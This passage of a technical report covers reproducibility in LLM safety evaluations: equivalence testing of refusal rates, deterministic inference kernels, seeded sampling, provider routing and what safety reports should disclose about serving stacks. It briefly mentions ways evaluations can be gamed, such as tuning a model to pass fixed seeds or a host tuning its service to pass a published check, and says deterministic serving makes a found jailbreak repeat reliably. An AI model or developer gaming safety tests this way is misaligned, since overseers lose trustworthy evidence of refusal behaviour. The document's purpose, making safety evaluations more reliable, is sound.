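The margin should depend on the decision the score will inform. Suppose a developer will release a model only if its attack success rate is below 5%, and it scores 3.5% on the evaluator's stack. A rise of 1.5 percentage points on the production stack would reach the limit, so the margin has to be smaller than that. It should be smaller still if the 3.5% is uncertain. If only an increase matters, the evaluator need only check the upper end of the interval. The evaluator should set the margin before seeing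 the results and shouldn't base it on the smallest difference the test can detect.

A margin can also be too wide to test anything. Kadadekar noted that the differences in flip rate between types of safety training fell well inside a margin of three points, but didn't claim equivalence. No model in that study had a flip rate above 2.39%, so no grouping of the models could have produced a difference of three points.

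Showing equivalence takes about as many prompts as finding a difference of the same size. If the two stacks' labels disagree on 2% of prompts and the true net change is zero, an evaluator needs about 1,700 prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within one percentage point, and about 6,900 for half a point.

These calculations use a normal approximation, which is poor when flips are rare. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that its error bars are unreliable for small benchmarks. In a paired test, the number of flips matters more than the number of prompts, so even 1,000 prompts can be too few. With zero flips, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the stacks never differ. The 3/n limit is better in that case. It also applies to the net change, which can't be larger than the disagreement rate.

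Individual labels can differ even when the overall rates are equivalent, so an evaluator who cares about particular prompts also needs to set a maximum disagreement rate. In the first case, the observed disagreement rate is 2.0%, with a 95% upper limit of about 2.9%. The stacks would pass a one-point margin on the net change but fail a requirement that at most 1% of labels differ.

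## Kernels and arithmetic that give identical results

Kernels return the same result every time if they always add in the same order. An engine can also compute with enough precision that the order almost never changes a token, or use integers, for which the order makes no difference. Developers had working versions of all three methods by late 2026. The methods differ in what they guarantee and in how much they slow the model down.

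### One order for every batch size

A batch-invariant kernel does the additions for each request in the same order, however many other requests share the batch. Zhang and colleagues describe two examples. In RMSNorm, one processor sums all the squares for a token, even if most of the GPU is idle. In a matrix product, one processor computes each output tile from start to finish, without split-K. A larger batch adds rows and tiles but does not change the sums in the existing rows.

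Attention is harder because a single processor can take too long to work through a long context. The kernel can still divide the context among several processors if the boundaries always fall at the same tokens, which requires a fixed split size rather than a fixed number of splits. Suppose the kernel always makes four splits. When it processes token 1,000 by itself, the boundaries fall after tokens 250, 500 and 750. When it processes the same token together with the rest of a 2,000-token prompt, they fall after 500, 1,000 and 1,500. With splits of 256 tokens, the boundaries before token 1,000 fall after tokens 256, 512 and 768 in both cases.

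LMSYS used a fixed split size in two of SGLang's attention backends, FlashInfer and Triton, and turned splitting off in the third, FlashAttention-3. Turning it off is simpler but can leave processors idle when a few requests have long contexts.

Chunked prefill also had to change, because the engine could cut a prompt in the middle of a split. SGLang now moves each cut to a multiple of the split size. In LMSYS's example of two 6,000-token prompts, the first chunk has room for 2,192 tokens of the second prompt. With a split size of 2,048, the chunk includes only 2,048 of those tokens, and the other 144 go into the next chunk.

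These kernels are slower because they do not adapt to the batch. LMSYS timed 256 requests to Qwen3-8B on one H200 GPU, with and without the deterministic mode. The table shows how much longer the deterministic mode took.

| Attention backend | 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 4,096 in, 4,096 out | 8,192 in, 8,192 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 42.6% | 46.0% | 24.4% |
| FlashAttention-3 | 27.2% | 30.2% | 35.7% |
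| Triton | 55.1% | 44.6% | 44.8% |

LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, which covers only the first two rows. Including Triton raises it to 39%. LMSYS contrasts the 34.35% with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines Lab reported for the first implementation, but it didn't rerun that implementation on the same workload. CUDA graphs probably account for much of the improvement, since they made SGLang's deterministic mode about 2.8 times as fast in a separate test.

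Measurements from 2026 fall both above and below LMSYS's average. Zhang and colleagues found that SGLang's batch-invariant kernels added 10% to 33% to the response time of Qwen3-8B on four H20 GPUs. Gond and colleagues measured an overhead of up to 56% for SGLang's deterministic mode. Evaluators can usually accept such a slowdown. At LMSYS's average, a one-hour evaluation would take about 80 minutes. A company that serves millions of users, however, would need correspondingly more GPUs.

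### The modes in vLLM and SGLang

An operator can switch on batch invariance in vLLM with a single environment variable. According to vLLM's documentation, the mode supports NVIDIA GPUs from the A100's generation onwards, AMD's Instinct GPUs and Intel GPUs. The developers have validated it on models including Llama 3.1, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3, and other models may also work. When several GPUs share a layer, the mode adds their partial sums in a fixed order and disables three alternative all-reduce programs. The mode may be slower, according to the documentation, which gives no figure.

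SGLang's deterministic mode works with chunked prefill, CUDA graphs and sampling at temperatures above zero. Prefix caching works with FlashAttention-3 and Triton, but SGLang's documentation lists it as unsupported with FlashInfer. If the operator doesn't choose a backend, SGLang selects FlashInfer or Triton on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, so an evaluator with a long shared system prompt could lose prefix caching without choosing to. LMSYS's slowdown figures don't include this loss, because LMSYS turned prefix caching off in both modes.

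### Any number of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels still give different results when the number of GPUs changes. Zhang and colleagues solved this with tree-based kernels, which add numbers in the same binary-tree order on any number of GPUs.

Suppose a sum consists of eight blocks. The kernel adds blocks 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, then adds neighbouring results until one total remains. A single GPU does all of these additions. With two GPUs, each handles one half, and the last addition combines their totals. With four, each adds one pair. Every set-up performs the same seven additions on the same numbers. An ordinary kernel would add all eight blocks in sequence on one GPU, but on two GPUs it would add four blocks on each and then combine the totals.

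The method requires the number of GPUs to be a power of two. It also needs a new all-reduce program, because NVIDIA's standard library uses a chain of GPUs within each machine and a tree only between machines.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models in up to 12 set-ups, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes and sampling answers with a fixed random seed. In ordinary BF16, Qwen3-8B gave 12 different answers to every AIME'24 problem, one per set-up. With batch-invariant kernels alone, it gave an average of 7.87 different answers per problem. This is close to the eight expected if batch size affected the answers on four and eight GPUs but not on one or two (1 + 1 + 3 + 3). With the tree-based kernels added, each model gave the same answer to a given problem in every set-up, and the token probabilities matched exactly.

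Together, the two sets of kernels increased response time by 22% to 63%. Much of the extra time comes from the tree-based matrix product, which runs at no more than 63% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard version in BF16.

Zhang and colleagues also put their kernels into FSDP, a system for training models on several GPUs, and compared it with vLLM. The two programs had computed different probabilities for the same text, but with these kernels they computed identical ones. Two engines can therefore give bitwise identical results, but only if they run the same kernels throughout, which here meant disabling chunked prefill in vLLM and using one attention kernel for both prefill and decode.

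### Fast kernels with a check afterwards

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, uses the ordinary fast kernels and corrects their output. The engine generates a run of tokens, then recomputes them in a fixed-shape pass, so the check doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. If the tokens match, the engine keeps them. Otherwise, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there.

Checking fewer tokens at a time requires more frequent checks but wastes less work when a token fails. Failures should be uncommon, since rounding seldom changes a token.

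LLM-42 checks only the requests that need repeatable answers, so its overhead grows with their share of the traffic. In a safety evaluation, every request needs the check, so selective checking doesn't reduce the overhead. The system would suit a company that answers an auditor's prompts on the same servers as its customers' requests. Cooper and colleagues point out that LLM-42 gives repeatable results only within one GPU architecture.

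### More precision

After measuring how much BF16 results vary, Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which makes rounding errors much smaller without changing the order of addition. It stores the weights in BF16, converts them to FP32 one layer at a time and does all the arithmetic in FP32. This takes 34% less memory than keeping everything in FP32. In their tests, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between set-ups.

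LayerCast does not guarantee identical results, because the kernels still add numbers in different orders. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks and compared an A100, an L40S and an H100. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of the answers differed on at least one pair of GPUs, depending on the model and benchmark. With LayerCast, no answers differed in seven of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, and at most 0.51% differed in the others. Even with LayerCast, the gap between the top two logits was still bitwise equal between the A100 and the L40S at only 4% of positions.

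Cooper and colleagues also examined whether some level of precision is safe. They measured the logit margin at 2.6 million positions and found that, for small values, the share of positions with a margin below x is roughly proportional to x:

P(margin ≤ x) ≈ ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17.

Making the error ten times smaller therefore makes changed tokens ten times rarer but never eliminates them. The median difference between GPUs was 0.063 in BF16. With ρ = 0.1, and assuming that half of all shifts narrow the margin, the chance of a change is about 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.3% per token. A 300-token answer would then change about 61% of the time. With LayerCast, the median difference between the A100 and the L40S was 0.000018, and the same estimate gives a 0.9% chance that a 10,000-token answer would change.

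Zhu and colleagues developed HEAL, which keeps most of the benefit of FP32 while using the GPU's fast 16-bit matrix units. They found that most of the error arises when a kernel rounds its FP32 result to 16 bits for storage, so HEAL also stores the part lost to rounding.

For matrix products, HEAL represents each input as a pair of FP16 numbers. For example, FP16 rounds 1.00012 to 1, which leaves a remainder of 0.00012. HEAL multiplies the remainder by 1,024 and stores the result, about 0.123, as a second FP16 number. The pair represents the original number with an error of at most about 0.00000003. HEAL then runs one matrix product for each part, divides the second result by 1,024 and adds it to the first.

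A second copy of the keys and values would use too much memory, so HEAL stores them as 16-bit integers with a shared scale. Integers are evenly spaced, whereas FP16 uses five of its bits for the exponent. The integer format is finer than FP16 for numbers above about one sixteenth of the largest, and about 16 times finer for the largest numbers.

Zhu and colleagues measured the time per generated token for Qwen3-14B, in milliseconds:

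| Arithmetic | A100 | H100 | AMD MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 108 | 42 | 55 |
| HEAL, partial version | 130 | 54 | 78 |
| HEAL, full version | 236 | 92 | 117 |
| FP32 with LayerCast | 1,332 | 547 | 243 |

The partial version applies the finer storage to attention but uses a single FP16 number for each input to other matrix products. It took 20% to 41% longer and still changed nearly 1% of the final answers in Zhu and colleagues' reproducibility test. The full version roughly doubled the time and changed fewer than 0.1%. The wording of the responses may change more often than the final answers do.

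FP32 with LayerCast was 13 times slower than BF16 on the H100, although Yuan and colleagues estimate that full FP32 only doubles the time. The number of requests may explain the difference. With few requests, a GPU spends most of its time reading weights, and FP32 weights take twice as long to read as BF16 weights. With many requests, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and an H100 does BF16 arithmetic 14.8 times as fast as FP32.

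### The same bits on different GPUs

Two GPU models can give different results even when they add numbers in the same order, because their matrix units round in different, undocumented ways. ReproFuse, a system by Cooper and colleagues, avoids these units and uses the GPU's ordinary circuits for fused multiply-add, which compute x × y + z with a single rounding. The IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic specifies that rounding exactly, so every compliant GPU returns the same bits.

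ReproFuse also holds constant everything else that could alter a sum. It chooses a kernel's settings from the matrix shapes alone, without searching for the fastest version. When Cooper and colleagues ran such a search on an A100, an L40S and an H100, it picked the same settings on every GPU for only three of nine shapes. For small batches, ReproFuse still uses split-K, but the number of parts depends only on the length of the sum, and a second kernel adds the parts in a fixed order. For decode batches of up to 64 requests, a request's result doesn't depend on the batch size.

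In tests of seven matrix products, all three GPUs returned identical bits. On the language benchmarks, only one output differed between GPUs, a GSM8K solution by Qwen3-4B that changed at one token but kept the same final answer. Cooper and colleagues traced the change to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't replace and which behaved slightly differently on the H100.

ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, mainly because it reads the weights in BF16 and converts them on the chip. It still doesn't use the matrix units, so it can't match BF16's speed when arithmetic is the bottleneck.

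### Integers

With integers, 256 + 1 + 1 is 258 in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes tritify, a program that runs language models without floating-point arithmetic. It converts each weight to an integer of about 19 bits and replaces functions such as the exponential with precomputed tables.

A half-billion-parameter Qwen model gave identical logits on an Apple processor and an AMD server processor, which have different instruction sets. Karim also split the 106-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air across three machines. They produced the same seven-token answer as a single machine, with identical internal values after all 46 layers. The evidence for GPUs is much weaker, since only one matrix product, and no whole model, matched between a GPU and a CPU.

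Tritify isn't batch-invariant, even though its addition is exact, because it scales the inputs to each matrix product by the largest value among them, which can come from another request in the batch. Karim reports this limitation and cites a program by N. Barry that avoids it for a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

Integer inference is also impractical for most evaluations today. One pass of the small Qwen model over 512 tokens took at least 11.4 seconds, and GLM-4.5-Air needed more than ten minutes for its seven tokens. The conversion changes the model slightly. On a 512-token test, the small model's top token differed from the floating-point version's at three positions. Karim's company, Pelloran, sells services based on tritify. The preprint omits some of the commands and checksums needed to repeat the experiments, which are planned for a later release.

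### What each method guarantees

In the table, "yes" means the design gives identical results under the stated conditions, "usually" means differences are rare but possible, and a dash means there is no direct evidence.

| Method | Repeated runs | Batch sizes | GPU counts | GPU models | Engines | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 10% to 56% overhead in most tests |
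| Tree-based and batch-invariant kernels | Yes | Yes | Yes, for powers of two | – | Yes, if both run the same kernels | 22% to 63% more time |
| LLM-42 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Grows with the share of checked requests |
| LayerCast | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | – | 4 to 13 times the time per token in FP32 |
| HEAL | Usually | – | – | Usually, for final answers | – | About twice the time per token |
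| ReproFuse | Yes | Yes, for up to 64 requests | – | Yes for matrix products, usually for text | – | Faster than LayerCast |
| Integer arithmetic (tritify) | Yes | No | Yes, when split across machines | Yes for two CPU types, one operation on a GPU | – | Far slower than ordinary inference |

For a safety evaluation on a single type of GPU, the batch-invariant mode of vLLM or SGLang is the sensible choice because it needs no new software and gives exactly repeatable results with a moderate slowdown. If another group has to repeat the evaluation on different GPUs, ReproFuse or HEAL comes closer to meeting that need, though both are research systems. None of these methods makes two unmodified engines produce identical results.

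### Why the setting needs a test

The guarantees hold only if every relevant operation in the engine follows the rule. vLLM's own test failed intermittently on L4 GPUs, partly because the compiler had replaced an invariant kernel. According to vLLM's current documentation, the mode runs without the compiler on several generations of NVIDIA GPUs, including the L4's, when it has tuned settings for the model. This should prevent such replacements in those cases.

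Zhang and colleagues added Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernels to vLLM and found that results could still change with the batch size, even on one GPU. Repeated runs could also differ. Both problems occurred when the model or batch was large enough to make GPU memory scarce. The researchers suspected that the cause was chunked prefill, which split prompts in ways they could neither see nor switch off. They had to process one request at a time in one of their experiments, which ran Qwen3-32B on two L40S GPUs.

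An evaluator should therefore test the deterministic mode on the actual model, GPU and engine version before relying on it. LMSYS's test suite is a good starting point. It runs one prompt at different batch sizes, mixes short and long prompts, and uses prompts with shared beginnings of different lengths. In 50 trials of the first test, SGLang gave three or four different outputs in its normal mode and one in its deterministic mode. It also makes sense to add a run with the GPU's memory nearly full, given the failure that Zhang and colleagues saw.

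The test should compare token probabilities as well as text. Two runs can produce the same text from different probabilities, as usually happens with LayerCast, and their text could still differ on a longer answer or a more finely balanced prompt.

### The fast stack that users meet

A score from a deterministic stack may not reflect how the deployed model behaves. Most companies serve their models with the fastest kernels they have, and batch sizes vary with traffic. When a model is finely balanced between refusing and complying with a prompt, the answer users get depends on that traffic. A deterministic stack gives the same answer every time, so an evaluator could run the prompt a thousand times, see only refusals, and miss the compliance that some users receive.

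This objection is correct about individual prompts but weaker for the overall rate. Batch-invariant kernels round differently from the fast kernels, but there is no reason to expect them to favour refusal or compliance, so the resulting flips should mostly cancel. That reasoning covers only rounding, however. The deterministic mode may also use a different attention backend, engine version or default settings, and hidden defaults have moved scores by ten points or more. The paired comparison described earlier can measure the total effect if one of the two stacks is the one deployed to users.

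A company could also remove the gap by serving its users with deterministic kernels, though this would bring the slowdown shown in the table. LLM-42 offers a way to measure the gap with less overhead. Each time it discards a token, the fast kernels have departed from the repeatable answer, so a log of discarded tokens on harmful prompts would show how often, and at which words, the fast stack behaves differently.

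### Does determinism hide dangerous answers?

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues more broadly against deterministic inference. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, but a deterministic run returns only one answer. According to the paper, safety tests based on such runs systematically underestimate rare but dangerous answers, which appear only when the evaluator samples many times and varies the prompt. It recommends aiming for answers with a stable distribution and meaning rather than identical bits.

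The warning is correct for greedy decoding. If a model complies with a harmful request in 2% of sampled answers, the greedy answer will probably be a refusal, and repeating the run will give the evaluator no new information. A hundred independent samples would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of including at least one harmful answer.

However, identical bits don't require greedy decoding. The paper itself separates deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and an engine can remove the noise while keeping the sampling. SGLang does this by adding a random number gᵢ to each token's logit zᵢ, divided by the temperature T, and choosing the token with the largest total:

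token = argmax (zᵢ/T + gᵢ), with gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ).

If the numbers uᵢ are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. SGLang computes the random numbers from a seed supplied with the request, so they don't depend on the batch. An evaluator can send the same prompt with seeds 1 to 100, get 100 different samples and publish the seeds. If one of the samples is harmful, anyone with the same stack can then regenerate it from its seed.

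The seeds make sampling reproducible only with batch-invariant kernels, because rounding differences can also change which token is sampled. SGLang's deterministic mode uses seed 42 for every request that doesn't specify one, so an evaluator who sends the same prompt 100 times without setting seeds would get the same answer 100 times.

The objection is partly right. Seeds vary the sampled answer but not the wording of the request, so they can't replace tests with paraphrases and other variations. A developer could also keep adjusting a model until it passes on a fixed list of seeds, and the score would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves on other seeds. Evaluators can avoid this by drawing new seeds for each evaluation and publishing them afterwards.

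*Stochastic CHAOS* also points out that determinism makes an exploit work reliably once someone has found it. This is a disadvantage in a public service that decodes greedily or lets users choose the seed, because an attacker can repeat a successful prompt and expect the same output. But determinism also lets a developer reproduce a reported jailbreak and check whether a fix works.

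## What a safety report should say about the serving stack

Another group can repeat a refusal test, or run a paired comparison against it, only if it knows which stack produced the published score. Research papers often leave this out. *The Silent Hyperparameter* includes a survey of more than 35,000 papers accepted at five leading conferences on machine learning and language processing from 2023 to 2025. Using a language model to sort them, the researchers found 9,018 papers whose authors had run open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) themselves. This table regroups the survey's counts:

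| What the paper provides | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A code repository with a list of the software it needs | 3,860 | 43% |
| A code repository without such a list | 1,778 | 20% |
| The engine's name, but no code | 1,000 | 11% |
| Neither code nor the engine's name | 1,717 | 19% |
| A link to another kind of page, which the survey did not check | 663 | 7% |

The third and fourth rows combine two groups. Of the 2,257 papers with no link to code, 820 (36%) named the engine. Another 460 papers linked to GitHub repositories that were deleted, empty or contained only documentation, and 180 of those papers named the engine. The survey's figure of 63% for repositories with a software list includes the 460 without code. Excluding those 460 raises the share to 68%.

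Even the best-documented papers may omit important details. A software list can name vLLM without giving its version, and it usually omits the GPU and batch size. Readers may still be able to identify the engine from a repository without a list, because the code has to call it. The survey covers research papers on all topics, not the safety reports that companies publish with new models, so it can't show how well those reports document the serving stack.

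### Models the evaluator runs

How much an evaluator can disclose depends on who controls the stack. Pape and colleagues sorted the 200 engines they found into 121 that users run themselves, 51 managed platforms and 28 routers, which pass requests on to other providers. They propose different rules for each group.

Evaluators who run the model themselves should report the engine and its version, the exact model file and number format, the hardware, the decoding settings, how they applied the chat template, and which optimisations were on. Pape and colleagues also recommend publishing a container, a packaged copy of the software environment, which helps if developers abandon the engine. At the time of the survey, 43 of the 121 self-hosted engines had gone six months without an update. A container doesn't include the GPU or its driver, so the report has to name those separately.

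*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), a paper on choosing between small and large models for each question, is an example of such disclosure. It lists the GPU, a Tesla T4, and the versions of PyTorch (2.10.0), Transformers (4.57.6) and CUDA (12.8), NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs. The researchers also recorded the revision of each model repository, which matters because a developer can upload new files under the same name. The table of versions has no row for the number format or the batch size, although Yuan and colleagues found that both can change a model's answers.

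The evaluator should settle these details before the run. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a platform for analysing brain scans whose developers fix the full configuration before each reported evaluation and store it in a "run card", a short machine-readable file. Fixing the configuration in advance would stop a safety evaluator from trying several stacks and publishing only the lowest attack success rate.

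### Models a company runs

On a managed platform, the evaluator can't see the kernels or the batches. Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, every setting sent with the request, and any revision number the service returns. They also recommend repeating important tests and treating the results as valid for a particular time, because the provider can change hidden parts of the stack.

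The name of an open model doesn't identify the service that ran it. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a test in which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on several hosting providers. The model's scores on a mathematics competition differed surprisingly between providers. Each score was an average over 32 runs, which removes much of the sampling noise, so the providers' set-ups are a more likely cause.

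*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted models, has a checklist that includes the measurement period, the provider, the context limit, and whether each request finished or needed a retry. The context limit could affect a safety score because a host with a short limit may reject or cut off a long jailbreak prompt.

### Seeds and fingerprints

Some services let the user set a random seed, but this fixes only the sampling, not the arithmetic.

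A system fingerprint is a code that the provider returns with each answer to identify its current server configuration. tianpan.co's *The deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026), a personal blog post, explains how OpenAI's version works. A changed fingerprint means that the backend has changed in a way that might affect reproducibility. Even if the fingerprint, seed and request settings all match, OpenAI's documentation says only that the outputs "will mostly be identical".

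A changed fingerprint is more informative than an unchanged one. If the fingerprint changes halfway through a test, the evaluator should report the two halves separately or run the test again. If it stays the same, the batches may still have differed. A fingerprint also doesn't reveal the engine or number format, and the evaluator has to trust the provider to update it.

Evaluators should save the fingerprint for every answer, since an update can arrive during a run. They should also repeat part of the test while the fingerprint is unchanged, to measure how much the answers vary without any announced change.

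### Requests that go through a router

A router offers many models through one connection and chooses a hosting provider for each request. Unless the evaluator restricts the router's choice, a single test can run on several stacks.

In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) measured the effect on a classification task. They used the router OpenRouter to label the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence at temperature 0, with eight models and 33 providers. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of the sentences got the same label all 100 times. On the researchers' own hardware, the labels were perfectly reproducible.

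A sentence counts as inconsistent if even one of its 100 labels deviates, so a low rate of deviating labels can produce the 26% figure. If every label independently had a 1.3% chance of deviating, only about 27% of sentences would get 100 identical labels (0.987¹⁰⁰). The true share of deviating labels could be higher, since deviations probably cluster on borderline sentences. The task also differs from a refusal test, so these rates don't apply to safety scores.

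Choosing one provider would not have solved the problem, because for five of the eight models, most of the variation came from within individual providers. Changing batches or a mix of GPU types at the same provider could explain this.

Retries can also change the mix of providers. Finn explains in *Weighted random fallback flattens to uniform under high error rates* that routing software commonly sends a failed request to another provider instead of returning the error. Suppose a router normally sends 90% of requests to provider A and 10% to provider B. If A starts rejecting half of its requests and B accepts everything, A answers 45% of the prompts and B answers 55%, so most of the test runs on B's stack even though the evaluator's settings haven't changed.

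Pape and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the router, its routing policy, the provider that answered each request, and whether retries or fallbacks were on. For a safety test, it is better to name one provider and switch fallbacks off, so that a failed request appears as an error.

### Checking a host against the developer

Because hosts differ, OpenRouter has introduced endpoints that use only providers with good results on tool calls. This helps people who build coding agents, but tool-call accuracy is weak evidence that a host preserves a model's refusals. A serving shortcut can weaken refusals while leaving accuracy almost unchanged, as happened when Qwen1.5-MoE ran with fewer experts.

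A developer of an open model could offer a better check by publishing a set of harmful and harmless prompts with the labels from its own servers. A host would run the same prompts and apply the paired test to the two sets of labels, with reruns on both sides. The developer would need to replace the prompts from time to time, because a host could otherwise tune its service to pass.

### Official guidance

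The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, on 30 January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as voluntary guidance for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses several of the draft's practices, including documenting test settings, tracking results over time and qualifying claims. The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals, and treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

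The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further on repeated runs, objecting that the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their own work on AI agents, they run each task five times because two agents with the same average score can fail in different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, which developers can then work on, while the other fails different tasks each time. Evaluators can't distinguish the two from a single run. Nor can they tell from one run whether a model that complies with 3% of harmful prompts would comply with the same prompts each time or with different ones.

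The most direct official advice on serving is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. The document warns that batching can make outputs vary at temperature zero, and that hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It advises evaluators to document the provider and "any known serving details", and to log the model version, code version and all relevant settings.

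The network also warns that factors such as quantization, engine bugs or a wrong chat template can degrade serving. It advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps. This would catch a fault like Ollama's repetition penalty, but it could miss one that mainly affects refusals, unless the developer has published refusal scores for the same prompts. The guidance is largely about capability tests, and refusal testing is outside its scope.

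Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in real use. An evaluator may therefore need to run the tests on two stacks, a deterministic one for reproducibility and the one that serves users for external validity.

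Documentation that follows a second NIST draft can omit the serving stack entirely. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) defines a model as its architecture and parameters only. Its template for describing a model has no field for the engine, number format or hardware used in a test, though it has an optional field for the stability and reproducibility of evaluation results.

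Amironesei and Dunietz explain that there is too little literature on documenting whole AI systems to support a standard, but their draft lets any interested party write a "profile" that adds fields to the template and makes them compulsory. A group of safety evaluators could write a profile that requires a description of the serving stack, without waiting for a standard on whole systems.

### A sample record

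The record below describes an invented test of an invented model, Example-8B-Chat, on 1,000 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. It extends Kadadekar's description of the stack in the batch-invariance experiment, which names the engine version, number format, temperature, length limit and GPU. A real record would have revision numbers and checksums (short codes that change if a file changes) in place of the descriptions.

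| Field | Value | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Time of run | 14 September 2026, 09:10 to 10:25 UTC | Mixing results from before and after an update |
| Weights | Example-8B-Chat, with repository revision and file checksum | Testing a different upload with the same name |
| Number format | BF16 for weights, arithmetic inputs, and stored keys and values | Overlooking quantization |
| Engine | vLLM 0.19.1, with container checksum | Missing a change in kernels or defaults |
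| Attention kernel | FlashAttention-3, automatic splits | Comparing different orders of addition unawares |
| Hardware | One H100, with driver version | Missing a change in GPU type or number |
| Batching | Up to 32 requests at once, scheduler log saved | Assuming that requests sent together shared a batch |
| Optimisations | Prefix caching, chunked prefill and CUDA graphs on; speculative decoding and batch-invariant mode off | Relying on defaults that differ between engines |
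| Prompt | Template checksum, token numbers saved, fixed date in the system prompt | A doubled start token or a prompt that changes daily |
| Decoding | Temperature 0, repetition penalty 1.0, limit of 1,024 tokens | A hidden penalty or an unnoticed cut-off |
| Safeguards | No separate filters on prompts or answers | Crediting the model with a filter's refusals |
| Failed requests | Three timeouts, all resent to the same server and answered | Counting an error as a refusal |
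| Scorer | Judge model, revision and instructions; one answer at a time | Mistaking a change in the judge for a change in the model |
| Repeat run | Six of 1,000 harmful-prompt labels changed, three each way | Blaming another stack for ordinary variation |
| Human check | One person read the six changed pairs and 100 others without seeing the labels | Counting a reworded refusal as compliance |
| Result | Complied with 34 of 1,000 harmful prompts (3.4%, 95% interval 2.4% to 4.7%); refused two of 200 harmless ones | Reading too much precision into the score, or missing indiscriminate refusal |
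| Data for each prompt | Labels public; harmful answers available to approved auditors | Losing the information needed for a paired test |

Readers who want to compare scores most need the number format, prompt tokens, decoding settings and scorer, because faults in these have caused the largest errors. The attention kernel and driver version matter mainly to readers trying to reproduce outputs bit for bit. If a managed service doesn't reveal what a field asks for, the evaluator should write "not disclosed by the provider" there, so that readers don't think the evaluator overlooked it.

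Few readers will study such a table, so the main text can give a short version: "The model complied with 34 of 1,000 harmful prompts on vLLM 0.19.1 in BF16, with greedy decoding on one H100 and up to 32 requests at once." The full record can go in an appendix or a separate file.

### What disclosure costs

An evaluator who runs an open model reveals almost nothing sensitive by naming the engine and GPU. A company that serves its own model may have better reasons for secrecy, since its kernels and batching methods affect its costs. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that some information is useful to readers but harmful to the organisation releasing it, and that attackers can use some of it too. For example, attackers could use a list of prompts that a model only narrowly refuses.

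Giving the public and the auditor different versions would resolve most of this conflict. The public version can give the number format, the decoding settings and whether the test used the production stack, while the auditor also sees the kernels and logs. The company can also publish a checksum of the full record, which will no longer match if the company later edits the file. A matching checksum doesn't prove that the record was accurate to begin with, so an auditor still has to inspect the servers or rerun some of the prompts.

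Production systems also change more often than safety reports do. Amironesei and Dunietz note that detailed documentation is harder to keep up to date. A company may use several stacks at once, as Anthropic did when it served Claude on three types of chip. Updating the report after every software release would be impractical, but a dated record remains accurate for the stack it describes. The company can then list the changes that will trigger a new test. The list should include a new number format, engine version, GPU type or decoding default, but it need not include adding more identical servers.

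Repeated runs are the most expensive part, because each one adds the full cost of generating and scoring the answers. The network describes it as an open question which practices evaluators with small budgets should put first. The evidence on serving stacks suggests starting with recording the settings and saving every answer. Recording the settings costs very little because software can collect most of them automatically, and saving the answers lets others rescore them later. One repeat run should come next. An evaluator who can't afford to repeat the whole test can repeat a random sample of the prompts.

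### What a release decision adds

Every published safety score should come with the settings, the number of failed requests, the scorer, the counts used to calculate the percentage and a measure of variation between runs. That is enough for a research paper that compares two training methods on one stack. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs results from the stack that will serve its users.

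Suppose the developer of Example-8B-Chat will release it only if the whole 95% interval for the attack success rate lies below 5%. The test above meets that condition, since the interval's upper end is 4.7%. But the production servers run the model in FP8, where it complies with 11 prompts it refused in the test and refuses 5 it complied with. Its attack success rate there is 4.0%, with an interval from 2.9% to 5.4%, so it fails the release condition.

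The difference between 11 and five flips could easily be chance (p = 0.21), so the developer can't conclude that FP8 made the model less safe. It also can't use the more favourable result, because its users will get the FP8 version. It should test more prompts in production. If the rate stayed at 4.0%, about 2,000 independent prompts would bring the upper end of the interval just below 5%.

For a release decision, the developer also needs to sample answers at the temperature users will get, separately test each production stack that differs in number format or engine, and test again when one of the listed changes occurs. For routine updates, the developer can first rerun a smaller set of borderline prompts and check whether the text of the answers changes. A large increase in changed answers would justify repeating the full test before the update reaches users.
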